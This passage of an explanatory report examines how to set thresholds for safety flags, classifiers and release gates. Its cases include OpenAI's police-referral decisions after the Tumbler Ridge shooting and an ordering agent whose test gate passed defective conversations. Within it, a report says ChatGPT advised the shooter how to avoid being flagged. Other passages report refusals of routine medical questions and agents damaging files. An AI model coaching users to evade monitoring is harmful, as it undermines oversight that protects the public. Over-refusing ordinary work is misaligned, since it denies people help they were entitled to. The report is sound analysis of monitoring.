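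Extra flags can also make people stop reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, the user had let the agent act without approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the files.

Fatigue also makes approvals a poor source of labels. Turan suggests adjusting thresholds based on what reviewers approve and reject. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than preference. If a developer counted every approved flag as a false alarm, approvals given out of fatigue would push the threshold up, and more events would proceed without review.

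### Why the cost threshold needs calibrated scores

The limit and capacity thresholds depend only on how the cases rank. The cost threshold compares a probability with a fixed number such as 0.2%, so it works only if the probability is calibrated.

Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested this on about 1,400 items from seven public safety benchmarks, half harmful and half benign. All six general-purpose language models in the main comparison were overconfident. Hu corrected them by temperature scaling, which divides the log odds of each score by a constant *T* chosen on separate items:

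$$\log\frac{q'}{1-q'} = \frac{1}{T}\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

The best value of *T* ranged from 2.7 for OLMo-2-7B to 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B, so a raw score of 99% became about 85% for OLMo and 62% for Llama after correction. The correction reduced calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

Temperature scaling didn't change any of the models' decisions, because each model flagged items that scored above 50%, and dividing the log odds by a constant leaves 50% where it is. It does shift any other threshold. To flag cases with at least a 0.2% chance of being an event at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, a developer needs a calibrated score of about 95% on balanced data. A 95% threshold on Llama's raw scores would flag cases with a real chance as low as about 0.014%, a fourteenth of the intended 0.2%. On OLMo's raw scores, it would flag cases with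 a chance as low as 0.03%. The developer has to apply temperature scaling first, then the prevalence correction from the first section, and then compare the result with 0.2%. Hu fitted each temperature on about 700 balanced items, so it is uncertain whether the correction holds for the extreme scores that matter when events are rare.

Adjusting the threshold can matter more than choosing a model. Hu compares models by the same average cost as above, counting each false alarm as 1. OLMo has the lowest average cost when at most 5% of content is harmful, even though it misses 54% of harmful items, because its false-alarm rate is only about 10%. If 1 in 10,000 items is harmful and a miss counts as much as 500 false alarms, flagging nothing would have an average cost of 0.05, about half that of OLMo's false alarms alone at its default threshold.

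Hu also simulated human review by removing the half of the items on which each model was least confident. This reduced the error rate on the remaining items from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B, but only from about 32% to 24.7% for OLMo. OLMo was confident in many of its mistakes, so those items weren't sent for review. Temperature scaling can't fix this, because it doesn't change which items a model is least confident about. Before paying for reviewers, a developer should check how many of the model's mistakes are among the items it is least confident about.

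### One threshold for many groups

A threshold that keeps the overall false-alarm rate within a limit can still far exceed that limit for some groups of inputs. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) built a detector that sorts inputs into clusters of similar text and scores each input by its distance from the centre of its cluster. For the model LLaMA3-8B, they set one threshold that flagged 5% of safe inputs overall. Of the 98 clusters with at least ten safe inputs, 71 had no false alarms, but 7 had more than half of their safe inputs flagged.

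The same score meant different things in different clusters. Chen and colleagues corrected for this by fitting a separate adjustment to the score in each cluster, which they kept close to an overall adjustment where a cluster had few labelled examples. They also tested the detector on two kinds of harmless text that were not in its training data. Before the correction, it flagged between 12% and 92% of this text, depending on the language model. Afterwards, it flagged at most 4.1%.

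That improvement required labels for 1% of the unsafe inputs and 1% of the new harmless text. One cluster held more than 60,000 unsafe inputs, so 1% means at least 600 labelled events, and a developer looking for rare attacks may not have that many. The labelled harmless examples also came from the same two sources as the test data, so the result doesn't show that the detector would handle text from a third source.

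Users of a deployed product can run into such differences. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found refusals on routine diagnoses of inherited metabolic diseases and on ordinary medical exam questions, at rates well above the average Anthropic had reported, which was under 5% of sessions. That average includes many people who never ask about medicine, so it is a poor guide to what a doctor will experience. The study could not determine whether Anthropic's biology classifier caused the refusals, and it predates the August update.

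If probabilities are calibrated within every group, and a missed event or a false alarm does as much harm in one group as in another, using the same probability threshold for all groups minimizes total harm, even if their false-alarm rates differ. Separate thresholds make sense when the same raw score corresponds to different risks in different groups, or when the developer wants to limit false alarms in each group. To check that limit, the developer needs enough non-events from every group.

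### Checking the threshold before and after release

A threshold will usually look better on the data used to set it than on new data. Bista and colleagues reserved 2,000 legitimate emails for setting the threshold and tested it on others. Their method, conformal calibration, flags a new email if

$$\frac{1+k}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where *n* is the number of reserved emails, *k* is how many of them score at least as high as the new one, and α is the false-alarm limit. With 2,000 emails and a 1% limit, the method flags a new email only if at most 19 of the reserved ones score as high. If new legitimate emails resemble the reserved ones, the false-alarm rate is at most 1% on average over possible samples. An individual sample can still give a threshold that exceeds the limit, especially a small one. With 100 emails, the standard deviation of the false-alarm rate was as large as its average, 0.6%,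 and Bista and colleagues recommend at least 1,000.

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the scorer, a threshold from an ordinary validation set gave a false-alarm rate of 4.0%, four times the 1% limit. Conformal calibration reduced this to 0.8%, but sensitivity fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. A likely reason for the excess false alarms is that Claude gave only 11 different scores, so many emails were tied at the threshold and the simpler method may have flagged all of them. If so, handling ties more carefully would have removed much of the difference between the methods. Sampling error can't explain the excess, because a 4% rate would have produced about 68 false alarms among the 1,705 legitimate emails in the validation set, where the limit allows only 17.

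Coarse scores also limit which thresholds are available. Under conformal calibration, Claude's false-alarm rate stayed at 0.8% when the allowed rate rose from 1% to 5%, because no usable score lay in between. Averaging three GPT-4o answers per email produced a finer scale and raised GPT-4o's sensitivity from 56% to 73%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%.

The developer then needs a separate test to measure the false-alarm rate. Among *n* non-events, the standard error relative to the rate itself is about

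$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{nf}}$$

To get this down to 10%, the test must produce about 100 false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, that requires 100,000 non-events. At the 0.003% rate needed for a capacity of 500 reviews, it requires more than three million.

If the developer draws 100,000 cases from ordinary traffic with a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, about ten will be events. The flag will fire on around 110 cases at most, and reviewers only need to label those to separate the false alarms from the real events. Measuring sensitivity is harder, because any events the flag missed are among the other 99,890 or so cases.

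The measured false-alarm rate holds only while the traffic stays similar. When Bista and colleagues set a threshold for another classifier, BERT, on legitimate emails from one source and tested it on those from a different source, the false-alarm rate was 2.1% instead of the intended 1%. They advise setting the threshold again on fresh data after any change to the model or its instructions. Changes in what users write are harder to notice, so many developers run drift tests, which compare recent inputs with an earlier sample.

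Drift tests also produce false alarms. A developer who tests 20 features of the data every day at the usual 5% significance level will get one false alarm a day on average when nothing has changed. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* compares five common detectors under repeated testing. The population stability index, one of the five, often gave false alarms on small batches but was much more stable on batches of more than about 200 cases.

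The study also tested the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. It reduced false alarms but often made the detectors less sensitive to real changes. For 20 features tested daily over 30 days, the correction lowers the level from 5% to about 0.008% per test. A standard two-sided test would then detect a change of three standard errors about 17% of the time, compared with 85% without the correction.

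Counting the daily flags is a simpler check. If the threshold normally produces 500 flags a day, a count more than 67 above or below that should occur by chance about once a year, assuming that cases are independent. A rise of about a quarter in the false-alarm rate would raise the average count to 567, the top of that range. Traffic also varies by weekday and season, so the developer should set the range from past counts. A steady count doesn't show that sensitivity has held up, because events are so rare that the flag could start missing many more of them while new false alarms replaced them in the count.

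## Referring ChatGPT users to the police: the Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, Canada, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account over violent content in June 2025, after staff debated telling the police and leaders decided against it. A mistaken referral does far more harm than a false block in auto mode, and a missed one can lead to deaths. OpenAI also rarely learns which of its referral decisions were wrong, so it can't set the threshold by counting errors.

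### From the flag to the attack

In June 2025, Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days, and an automated review system flagged the posts. About a dozen employees then debated whether to call the police, according to Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report based on anonymous sources. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relays a later Journal report, adds that some employees saw the posts as a sign of real violence to come and that OpenAI's leaders overruled them.

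OpenAI said its rule was to refer a user to police only if the activity showed "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" (CityNews, *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*, 2026). It found no credible or imminent planning, so it banned the account without telling anyone outside the company. Van Rootselaar got around the ban with a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after police named her as the attacker.

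She shot her mother and stepbrother at home, then five students and a teaching assistant at the local secondary school. Two days later, OpenAI asked the provincial government for a contact at the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, according to Global News' *Federal government raises concerns over OpenAI safety measures after B.C. tragedy* (2026).

Four separate steps led to the outcome:

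| Step | Question | Result for the account in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated flag | Should a person look at this account? | Yes |
| Human review | Did the user break the rules, and is the user dangerous? | Rules broken, staff divided on the danger |
| Ban | Should the user lose access? | Yes, but she opened another account |
| Referral | Should the police know? | No |

The automated flag worked on this account. A more sensitive classifier would not have helped, because the case had already reached people who took it seriously. Only a lower referral threshold would have sent it to the police. It is less clear how well the flags worked on the second account. In September, the magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar on how to avoid being flagged, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026).

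The word "imminent" probably mattered a great deal. The attack came more than seven months after the ban, so even a reviewer who knew its date in June 2025 could have concluded that it was not imminent. A rule that requires imminence will exclude some dangerous people who are slow to act, however well reviewers read the conversations.

### What OpenAI changed

On 26 February 2026, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, wrote to Canadian ministers after a meeting in Ottawa that had left them disappointed. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* quotes her as saying that OpenAI had made its referral threshold "more flexible" several months earlier, on the advice of mental-health, behavioural and law-enforcement experts. A user can now be referred without mentioning the target, means or timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that under the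 new criteria OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June 2025.

That is weak evidence that the new criteria work, because OpenAI applied them to this account knowing what the user later did. A fairer test would mix the June 2025 conversations with those of users who described similar violence but, as far as anyone knows, never hurt anybody. Reviewers who didn't know whose conversations they were reading would apply the criteria to all of them. The test would show whether they would refer Van Rootselaar and how many of the other users they would refer.

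If OpenAI relaxed its criteria before 10 February, it could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned, and might have referred Van Rootselaar before the attack. Global News asked when the change was made, but OpenAI had not given a date when the article appeared. In March, the Canadian government asked the company to review previously flagged cases. A developer that lowers a threshold should always do this, since the old cases are already on file and some of the people in them may still be dangerous.

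The letter also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. According to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, replied that he had not yet seen a detailed plan and that Canadians deserved more clarity about how OpenAI applies its thresholds.

Two months later, OpenAI described the whole process in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Automated systems, including classifiers and reasoning models, flag accounts and conversations. Trained staff then read each flagged case in context and dismiss it, ban the user or escalate it. Escalated cases get a deeper investigation using structured criteria, and mental-health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. This standard has nearly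 the same wording as in June 2025, but reviewers can now infer the risk from less explicit evidence.

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced in a post on community safety that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out that the post gives no figure for any earlier quarter. But Mint reports that around the summer of 2025 the company typically referred about 15 to 30 cases a year. More than 200 referrals in a quarter is equivalent to over 800 a year, at least about 27 times the earlier rate.

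ChatGPT's user base has not grown nearly that fast. The increase could come from a lower referral threshold, more sensitive automated flags, more reviewers or all of these. The comparison is rough, because the earlier figure comes from anonymous sources and the two counts may cover different kinds of case. But even if the true increase is several times smaller, OpenAI now refers far more people than it did when it reviewed Van Rootselaar's account.

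### From 12 million flags to a few referrals

Nobody knows how many ChatGPT users are planning an attack. Suppose that 120 of 1.2 billion are, or one in 10 million. An automated flag with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate would flag 108 of them and 12 million other users. About one flagged user in 111,000 would be planning an attack. For half of the flagged users to be planning one, the flag could raise only one false alarm for every 11 million harmless users.

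No classifier that reads conversations is likely to be that accurate, so a developer has to narrow the group in stages. Here is an example with invented pass rates. Each rate applies only to the users who reach that stage, so the calculation does not assume that errors at different stages are independent:

| Stage | Planners passed on | Others passed on | Planners left | Others left | Precision |
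|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated flag | 90% | 1% | 108 | 12,000,000 | 0.0009% |
| Second automated check | 90% | 1% | 97 | 120,000 | 0.08% |
| Human review | 80% | 2% | 78 | 2,400 | 3% |
| Investigation and referral | 70% | 5% | 54 | 120 | 31% |

OpenAI doesn't say whether it runs a second automated check before human review, but it must somehow reduce the number of accounts people read. At five minutes per account, reading 12 million accounts would take a million hours, while reading 120,000 would take 10,000 hours, which a small team could manage in a year.

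The four stages cut the number of wrongly suspected people from 12 million to 120. They also lose 66 of the 120 planners, although no single stage loses more than 30% of those who reach it. Each stage tends to lose a different kind of case:

- The automated flag can miss plans that no single message reveals. OpenAI says that some risks become clear only from a pattern within a long conversation or across several.
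- A second automated check may accept a user's claim that the violence is fiction.
- Human reviewers are short of time, and after thousands of harmless accounts they may expect the next one to be harmless too.
- The referral stage can drop someone whom every earlier stage correctly passed on, if the criteria require a kind of evidence that the user never wrote down.

Van Rootselaar's case stopped at the referral stage. If most losses happened there, a developer would gain little by improving only the automated flag. In the example, perfect sensitivity at the first stage would add six planners to the final referrals, while perfect sensitivity at the last stage would add 23.

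The last stage also has the most doubtful pass rates. By then, most of the obviously harmless accounts are gone, and the harmless ones that remain look very much like planners' accounts. Some belong to people who fantasise about violence at length but will never act on it. If investigators referred 20% of these remaining harmless accounts instead of 5%, mistaken referrals would rise from 120 to 480 and precision would fall from 31% to 10%.

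A stricter referral rule would score better by that measure. If it passed on only 20% of the planners and 0.5% of the others, OpenAI would refer 28 people, 16 of them planners, for a precision of 56%. The looser rule in the table would add 39 planners and 108 other people. The choice between the two rules depends on whether reaching those 39 planners justifies the 108 mistaken referrals, which can't be judged from the average precision of either rule.

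### Why outcomes can't set the referral threshold

A developer can tune most flags by checking which ones were correct. For example, an email filter's owner can look at the blocked messages and see which were legitimate. But to check a police referral, OpenAI would need to know what the user did later, which it can rarely observe.

OpenAI usually hears nothing more about the users it doesn't refer to the police. In the summer of 2025, according to Mint, staff discussed a teenager in Texas who had role-played shooting his classmates and uploaded a map of his school and pictures of himself holding a gun. OpenAI's leaders chose not to contact the police, and employees know of no violence by him since. That doesn't show the decision was right. If five users each had a 20% chance of carrying out an attack, referring all five might well be sensible, even though on average four of them would never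 attack anyone.

OpenAI will also fail to link some attacks to its users. The company connected Van Rootselaar to her accounts after police named her. It may never connect an attacker who used a false name, or whose crime made only the local news. Treating every user without a known attack as harmless therefore makes the miss rate look too low.

When OpenAI refers someone to the police, the referral can change the outcome. Mint also describes a student in Tennessee whom OpenAI reported to the police for apparently planning a school shooting. If that student never attacks anyone, that won't show whether the police prevented an attack or there would never have been one.

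Referrals look less accurate as police prevent more attacks, and the effect on measured error rates can be very large. Suppose that all 120 planners in the example would attack if nobody stopped them, and that police prevent 90% of the attacks they hear about. About five of the 54 referred planners would still attack. They would be only 3% of the 174 people referred, although 31% had been planning attacks. All 66 planners whom OpenAI didn't refer would attack. Anyone who later counted the attackers would find about 71, including about five whom OpenAI had referred, and would estimate its sensitivity at 8% instead of 45%.

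Counting arrests instead also has problems. Police in Brazil arrested a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers, after OpenAI passed information about him to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's justice ministry. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the farmer spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

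If the police acted mainly on the conversations that OpenAI sent them, the arrest does not independently confirm OpenAI's judgement. This is the same shared-error problem as in guard benchmarks. Evidence from outside the conversations, such as a weapon or a written plan, would be a much better label.

OpenAI's October post links to this case to support its claim that referrals help disrupt violent plots. But 54 days before 13 August is 20 June, so unless his time in custody had gaps, OpenAI must have made the referral before the third quarter began, and it can't be one of the 200 referrals. The post's other example is a cyberstalking case in Florida.

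Tumbler Ridge doesn't reveal the miss rate either. The case shows which step stopped the referral, but calculating a miss rate requires a count of all the users planning violence whom reviewers saw. If OpenAI had correctly referred 20 such users in 2025 and missed one, the miss rate would be about 5%, but if it had correctly referred one and missed one, the rate would be 50%. The public knows about this miss because eight people died, and knows almost nothing about the other cases.

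The usual remedy for missing outcomes is to make some decisions at random. OpenAI could refer a random half of the borderline cases and compare what happened in the two groups. Few people would accept this when reviewers believe that someone may be about to kill. The comparison would also require an enormous number of cases, because attacks are rare even among people who alarm the reviewers.

OpenAI therefore has to set the threshold largely by judgement. Mint reports that staff from investigations, operations, product policy and legal worked through about ten cases in the summer of 2025 to decide on criteria. Discussing real cases is a sensible way to find out where people disagree, but ten cases are far too few to estimate an error rate. Even if the ten had been a random sample and every decision had been correct, the true error rate could be as high as 26%.

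The earlier stages are easier to tune because reviewers' decisions can serve as reference labels. OpenAI can measure how many automated flags its reviewers escalate, and can insert invented conversations to test whether the system flags them. For the referral stage, it could have outside experts reread a sample of the investigated cases without knowing which ones it had referred. In the example, investigators review only about 2,500 accounts, so the experts could reread a large share. That would show whether OpenAI applies its criteria consistently, though the experts might all be wrong about who is dangerous.

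### The arguments over a lower threshold

The case for referring more people doesn't depend only on hindsight. Some of OpenAI's staff wanted to report Van Rootselaar at the time, and the investigations team was pressing for far more referrals in general. The police can also know things that OpenAI doesn't. Before the attack, officers had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental-health concerns but didn't have her descriptions of shootings, while OpenAI had the descriptions but didn't know about the visits.

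Combining the two can greatly improve predictions. In the example, 3% of the people who pass human review are planning an attack. Suppose that some entry in police records is ten times as common among the planners in this group as among the others. A person with that entry would have a 24% chance of being a planner, by the odds form of Bayes' rule. The police could check their records before deciding on a visit. This would add a screening stage that most innocent people would never notice.

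This argument has limits. Someone with a history of mental illness would be more likely to get a police visit than someone without that history who wrote the same words. The police in Tumbler Ridge had already been to the house several times, and it is uncertain what they would have done with a report of violent writing that named no target and no date.

OpenAI objects to over-enforcement on the grounds that an unannounced police visit can distress a young person and their family, and that referrals raise privacy concerns. In 2025 its legal team argued for giving users more privacy, reportedly echoing the views of its chief executive, Sam Altman. In April 2026, after the shooting, Altman publicly apologised for not alerting the police.

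Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, expects OpenAI's stricter monitoring to flag more people wrongly. In CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), he recalls that automated reporting of child abuse images caught parents who had photographed their child in the bath, and that innocent people struggled to get off no-fly lists. Both examples show that a false alarm can harm people long after someone has found the mistake. Leyton-Brown doesn't oppose monitoring, but he thinks society should have a say in how it works and what privacy people can expect.

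The break-even rule from the previous sections can't settle this dispute, but it does show what the dispute is about. It needs one change, because a referral helps only if the police prevent the attack. Let *c* be the harm of a mistaken referral, *L* the harm of an attack and *e* the chance that a referral prevents it. Referring someone with probability *p* of attacking is then worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{c}{c+eL}$$

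Suppose an attack is 10,000 times as bad as a mistaken referral and police prevent a quarter of the attacks they hear about. The threshold is then 0.04%. In the example, the accounts left after the second automated check have an average chance of 0.08%, so the rule would favour referring all 120,000 to the police as a group, before any person had read them.

The calculation goes wrong because *e* depends on how many people OpenAI refers. A police force that can look carefully into 200 reports can't do the same with 120,000, and it would overlook the planners among them. If *e* fell to 1%, the threshold would rise to about 1%, and referral would make sense only after human review. Anyone who argues for a much lower threshold therefore has to explain what the police would do with the additional reports, as well as how bad a missed attack is.

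The harm of a false alarm also depends on the response. A phone call does less damage than armed officers at the door, and a paused account does less than either. OpenAI's newest measures introduce milder responses earlier. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when someone fixates on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such endings. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, since July, parents who have linked their account to their teenager's receive an alert if OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over violence. A lower threshold is easier to justify for these steps than for a police referral, though ending a conversation may push a dangerous person towards a service with no monitoring.

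OpenAI's June 2025 threshold for referring users to the police was probably too strict. The company had hundreds of millions of users but referred perhaps 30 a year, and it has since concluded that it should have referred a case its own staff wanted to report. It is much harder to say whether the current threshold is too loose, because OpenAI has published almost nothing about the people it now refers.

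### Figures that would let outsiders judge

"Over 200 referrals" could describe 150 disrupted attacks or 200 frightened families. Outsiders could learn much more from these figures:

| Figure | What outsiders could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Accounts flagged, and accounts that a person reviewed | How much of the filtering is automatic |
| Accounts banned, investigated and referred | How selective each later stage is |
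| Police response: no action, visit, arrest, charge, conviction | How many referrals led nowhere, and how many found other evidence |
| Known attackers with an account, and where each case stopped | Which stage loses the most cases |
| Results of blind second reviews | How consistently staff apply the criteria |

None of these would give the true miss rate. But the police responses would at least show which referrals turned up a weapon and which gave officers no cause for concern. OpenAI would need the police to report back, which many forces may be unwilling or legally unable to do.

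OpenAI already publishes comparable figures in its report on government requests for user data. From July to December 2025, it received 75 requests for the content of users' conversations and disclosed data in response to 62. It also received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in response to one. These figures don't include OpenAI's own referrals to the authorities.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, with updates every six months. The report is to include anonymised examples and "relevant data". Rijo notes that OpenAI has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans.

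Courts and regulators may make more information public. Families of the victims, a school district and the province of British Columbia have sued OpenAI. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, rejected OpenAI's request to keep Van Rootselaar's conversations under seal. She allowed the parties to redact instructions for making weapons and one name, and set 8 December as the date for publicly filing the rest of the complaints. She gave them more time to agree on what to redact from the full chat logs.

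British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI in September to hand over documents about its policies and its exchanges with Van Rootselaar. OpenAI has asked a court to review that order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The province's coroners service has announced an inquest. Canada's justice minister threatened legislation in February, and in November British Columbia's departing attorney general was still calling for changes to the Criminal Code.

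Once the chat logs are public, independent experts can judge whether the conversations of June 2025 met the old criteria or the new ones. But they will know how the case ended, and they will have no conversations for comparison from users who wrote similar things and harmed nobody. The anonymised examples in OpenAI's report could supply some, if the company includes users it decided not to refer.

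## A release gate that reported no defects

OpenAI rarely finds out whether a police referral was right. A developer testing a model before release can check results more easily, because every test output is on file for a person to read. Reading them all takes time, so developers often use an automated grader and release the model if few enough outputs fail. This requirement is called a release gate. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a gate that passed all 100 conversations in a batch where human review found 23 distinct defects. The gate reported no defects for a simple reason, but even a developer with a better gate has to work out how many real failures a given number of flags indicates.

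### The ordering agent and its gate

The agent takes food and drink orders by chat, in English and Mandarin, for a Singapore coffee brand. It searches the menu, fills a cart, and is supposed to place an order only after the customer explicitly confirms it. A script generated test conversations of five to nine customer turns from 34 kinds of scenario, such as large groups and cancelled orders.

A grader read each conversation and gave a pass or fail for intent, brand voice and personalisation. It could also write a note about a suspected bug. A separate program, the gate, gave each conversation a verdict that could block a release. The gate did not use the grader's scores or notes, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

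To establish the defects independently, an analyst read the full conversations and the agent's calls to its tools. A fault counted as a pattern only if it recurred in several conversations, scenarios or languages. Zhang and colleagues report three batches:

| Conversations | Found by review | Caught automatically |
|---|---|---|
| 166–196 | 9 patterns | 2 patterns (22%) |
| 166–265 | 23 distinct defects, 7 further patterns | none |
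| 1–160, after fixes | 85 confirmed issues, 14 further patterns | no share reported |

With only nine patterns, the 95% interval for the 22% catch rate is 6% to 55%. A running estimate over all batches is about 18%, which gives the paper its title. Zhang and colleagues attribute the two catches to the gate, but the first batch is the first 31 conversations of the second batch, and the gate passed everything in the second batch (conversations 166 to 265). It therefore can't have caught two patterns in the first. The 22% is probably the catch rate for the grader's own log of low scores, and the gate's rate is zero.

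The count of 23 defects depends on one analyst's judgement. To check human review in general, two annotators separately read 80 conversations without seeing the grader's output. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in nine, and eight of these were the same. The first annotator therefore found eight of the second's nine, or 89%. If the two missed defects independently, this suggests that about 17 of the 80 conversations were defective. Both probably missed subtle defects, so the true number may be higher.

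### Why the gate missed the defects

Zhang and colleagues report that the grader was best at catching faults visible in a single message, such as an invented statistic or a reply in Vietnamese to an English speaker, and worst at catching faults that depend on earlier turns. In one scenario, a customer fills a cart, mentions a dairy allergy and asks to confirm the order anyway. To judge the agent's reply, the grader has to check the allergy against the items already in the cart. In another, "confirm my order" refers to an offer made before two questions about caffeine and lattes, and the agent can lose track of the offer or change its price. Their ratings of the grader run from "medium" to almost none and are not counts, so they give only a rough ordering.

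The grader's scoring categories were also too narrow. Reviewers confirmed 30 patterns, 15 of which concerned the state of the order, safeguards such as the confirmation step, recovery from problems, or safety. The grader had no category for any of these. In a log of 220 conversations, it wrote bug notes on 125. A keyword search classed 114 of the notes as about confirmations or the cart, and the grader had recorded the fault under brand voice in 113 of those cases.

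None of this affected the gate, which passed all 220. In an earlier log of 381 conversations, it failed 121, all because the agent had not responded. By design, the gate could detect only the bad answers that its fixed rules could catch, and a better grader would not have changed that.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the grader often detects defects but the system discards its notes. They propose adding the missing categories and letting defects in those categories fail a conversation. But they don't report checking the notes against human review. The grader wrote notes on 57% of conversations, while the two annotators together found defects in only 20% of the conversations they reviewed. If the two samples are similar, at most about a third of the notes were on defective conversations, and a gate that acted on every note would fail more than half of all conversations, mostly wrongly.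 The annotators may have missed defects that the grader detected, so the developer should have people check a sample of the notes before letting the gate use them.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Suppose that the gate does use the grader, and that the developer has measured the grader's errors. Write *p* for the flagged rate, the share of all outputs that the grader flags. As before, π is the true rate of failures, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-alarm rate. Flags come from real failures and from false alarms:

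$$p = s\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)$$

Solving for π gives

$$\pi = \frac{p-f}{s-f} = \frac{p+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

where specificity is 1 − *f*. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening. The numerator removes the flags that false alarms would produce on their own, and the denominator allows for the failures that the grader misses.

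If a grader with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 1.5% of outputs, the true rate is 0.5/79, or about 0.63%, less than half the flagged rate. If specificity is really 98.5%, false alarms account for every flag and the true rate is zero. If specificity is 99% but sensitivity is really 70%, the estimate rises only to 0.72%. In general, a small error in the false positive rate *f* changes the estimate by (1 − π)/π times as much as an equal error in the sensitivity *s*, where π is the true rate. Here that ratio is 157.

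The developer therefore needs many labelled non-events to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. Even if everything else were known exactly, the developer would need about 1,500 of them for the 95% interval around 0.63% to exclude zero. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which checks whether recommended items exist in a catalogue, had too few for the film catalogue MovieLens. It estimated specificity from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

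A confidence interval has to include the uncertainty in the error rates as well as in the flagged rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a grader to decide whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar, and measured its specificity as 91 out of 94. Three false alarms in 94 are compatible with a true false-alarm rate from about 0.7% to 9%. The study therefore recalculates the correction 10,000 times, with a new random draw of the sensitivity, specificity and flagged rate each time. This recalculation can't remove errors in the human labels. Because of those errors, the measured rates describe agreement with the labeller instead of accuracy, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out.

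### Where the correction breaks down

If the grader flags nothing, *p* is zero and the formula gives −*f*/(*s* − *f*), which is zero or negative whatever the true rate. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a silent gate says nothing about the true rate without independent human data. That is right for their gate, but a silent grader with a known, decent sensitivity is informative. By the rule of three, no flags in *n* outputs puts the flagged rate below about 3/*n*. The flagged rate is at least *s*π, so

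$$\pi \lesssim \frac{3}{n\,s}$$

If a grader flags none of 100 outputs, the upper bound on the defect rate is about 4% when the grader's sensitivity is 80% and about 15% when it is 20%. At a sensitivity of 3% or below, the bound reaches 100%, so the result doesn't rule out any defect rate.

The denominator, *s* − *f*, is known as Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses, so a weak grader makes it small, and any error in the numerator is multiplied by 1/*J*. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a gate that flags 10% of cases and has a sensitivity of about 20%. The true failure rate is 50% if specificity is 100%, and 33% if it is 95%. It would be zero if specificity were 90%, a case they don't include. They suggest such a gate undercounts failures by a factor of three to six, but this range is only an illustration because nobody had measured the specificity.

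They also warn that their 20% is the share of patterns caught, while the formula requires the share of individual faulty turns caught. These shares can differ greatly. If a pattern occurs ten times and the grader has a 2.5% chance of flagging each occurrence, it has a 22% chance of flagging the pattern at least once. Suppose the grader flags 1% of turns and makes no false alarms. Dividing by 22% gives an estimated fault rate of 4.5%, but the correct divisor is 2.5%, which gives 40%.

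### Prediction-powered inference

The main alternative, prediction-powered inference (PPI), corrects the grader's flagged rate without separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. People label a random sample of the outputs, and the developer subtracts the grader's average error on that sample from its flagged rate on all outputs. Suppose the grader flags 1.5% of 100,000 outputs. In a random sample of 1,000, it flags 16 and people find seven failures. The grader overstated the rate in the sample by 0.9 percentage points, so the estimate for all outputs is 0.6%.

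A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight, λ, that determines how much the grader counts:

$$\hat\pi = h + \lambda\,(g_{\text{all}} - g_{\text{sample}})$$

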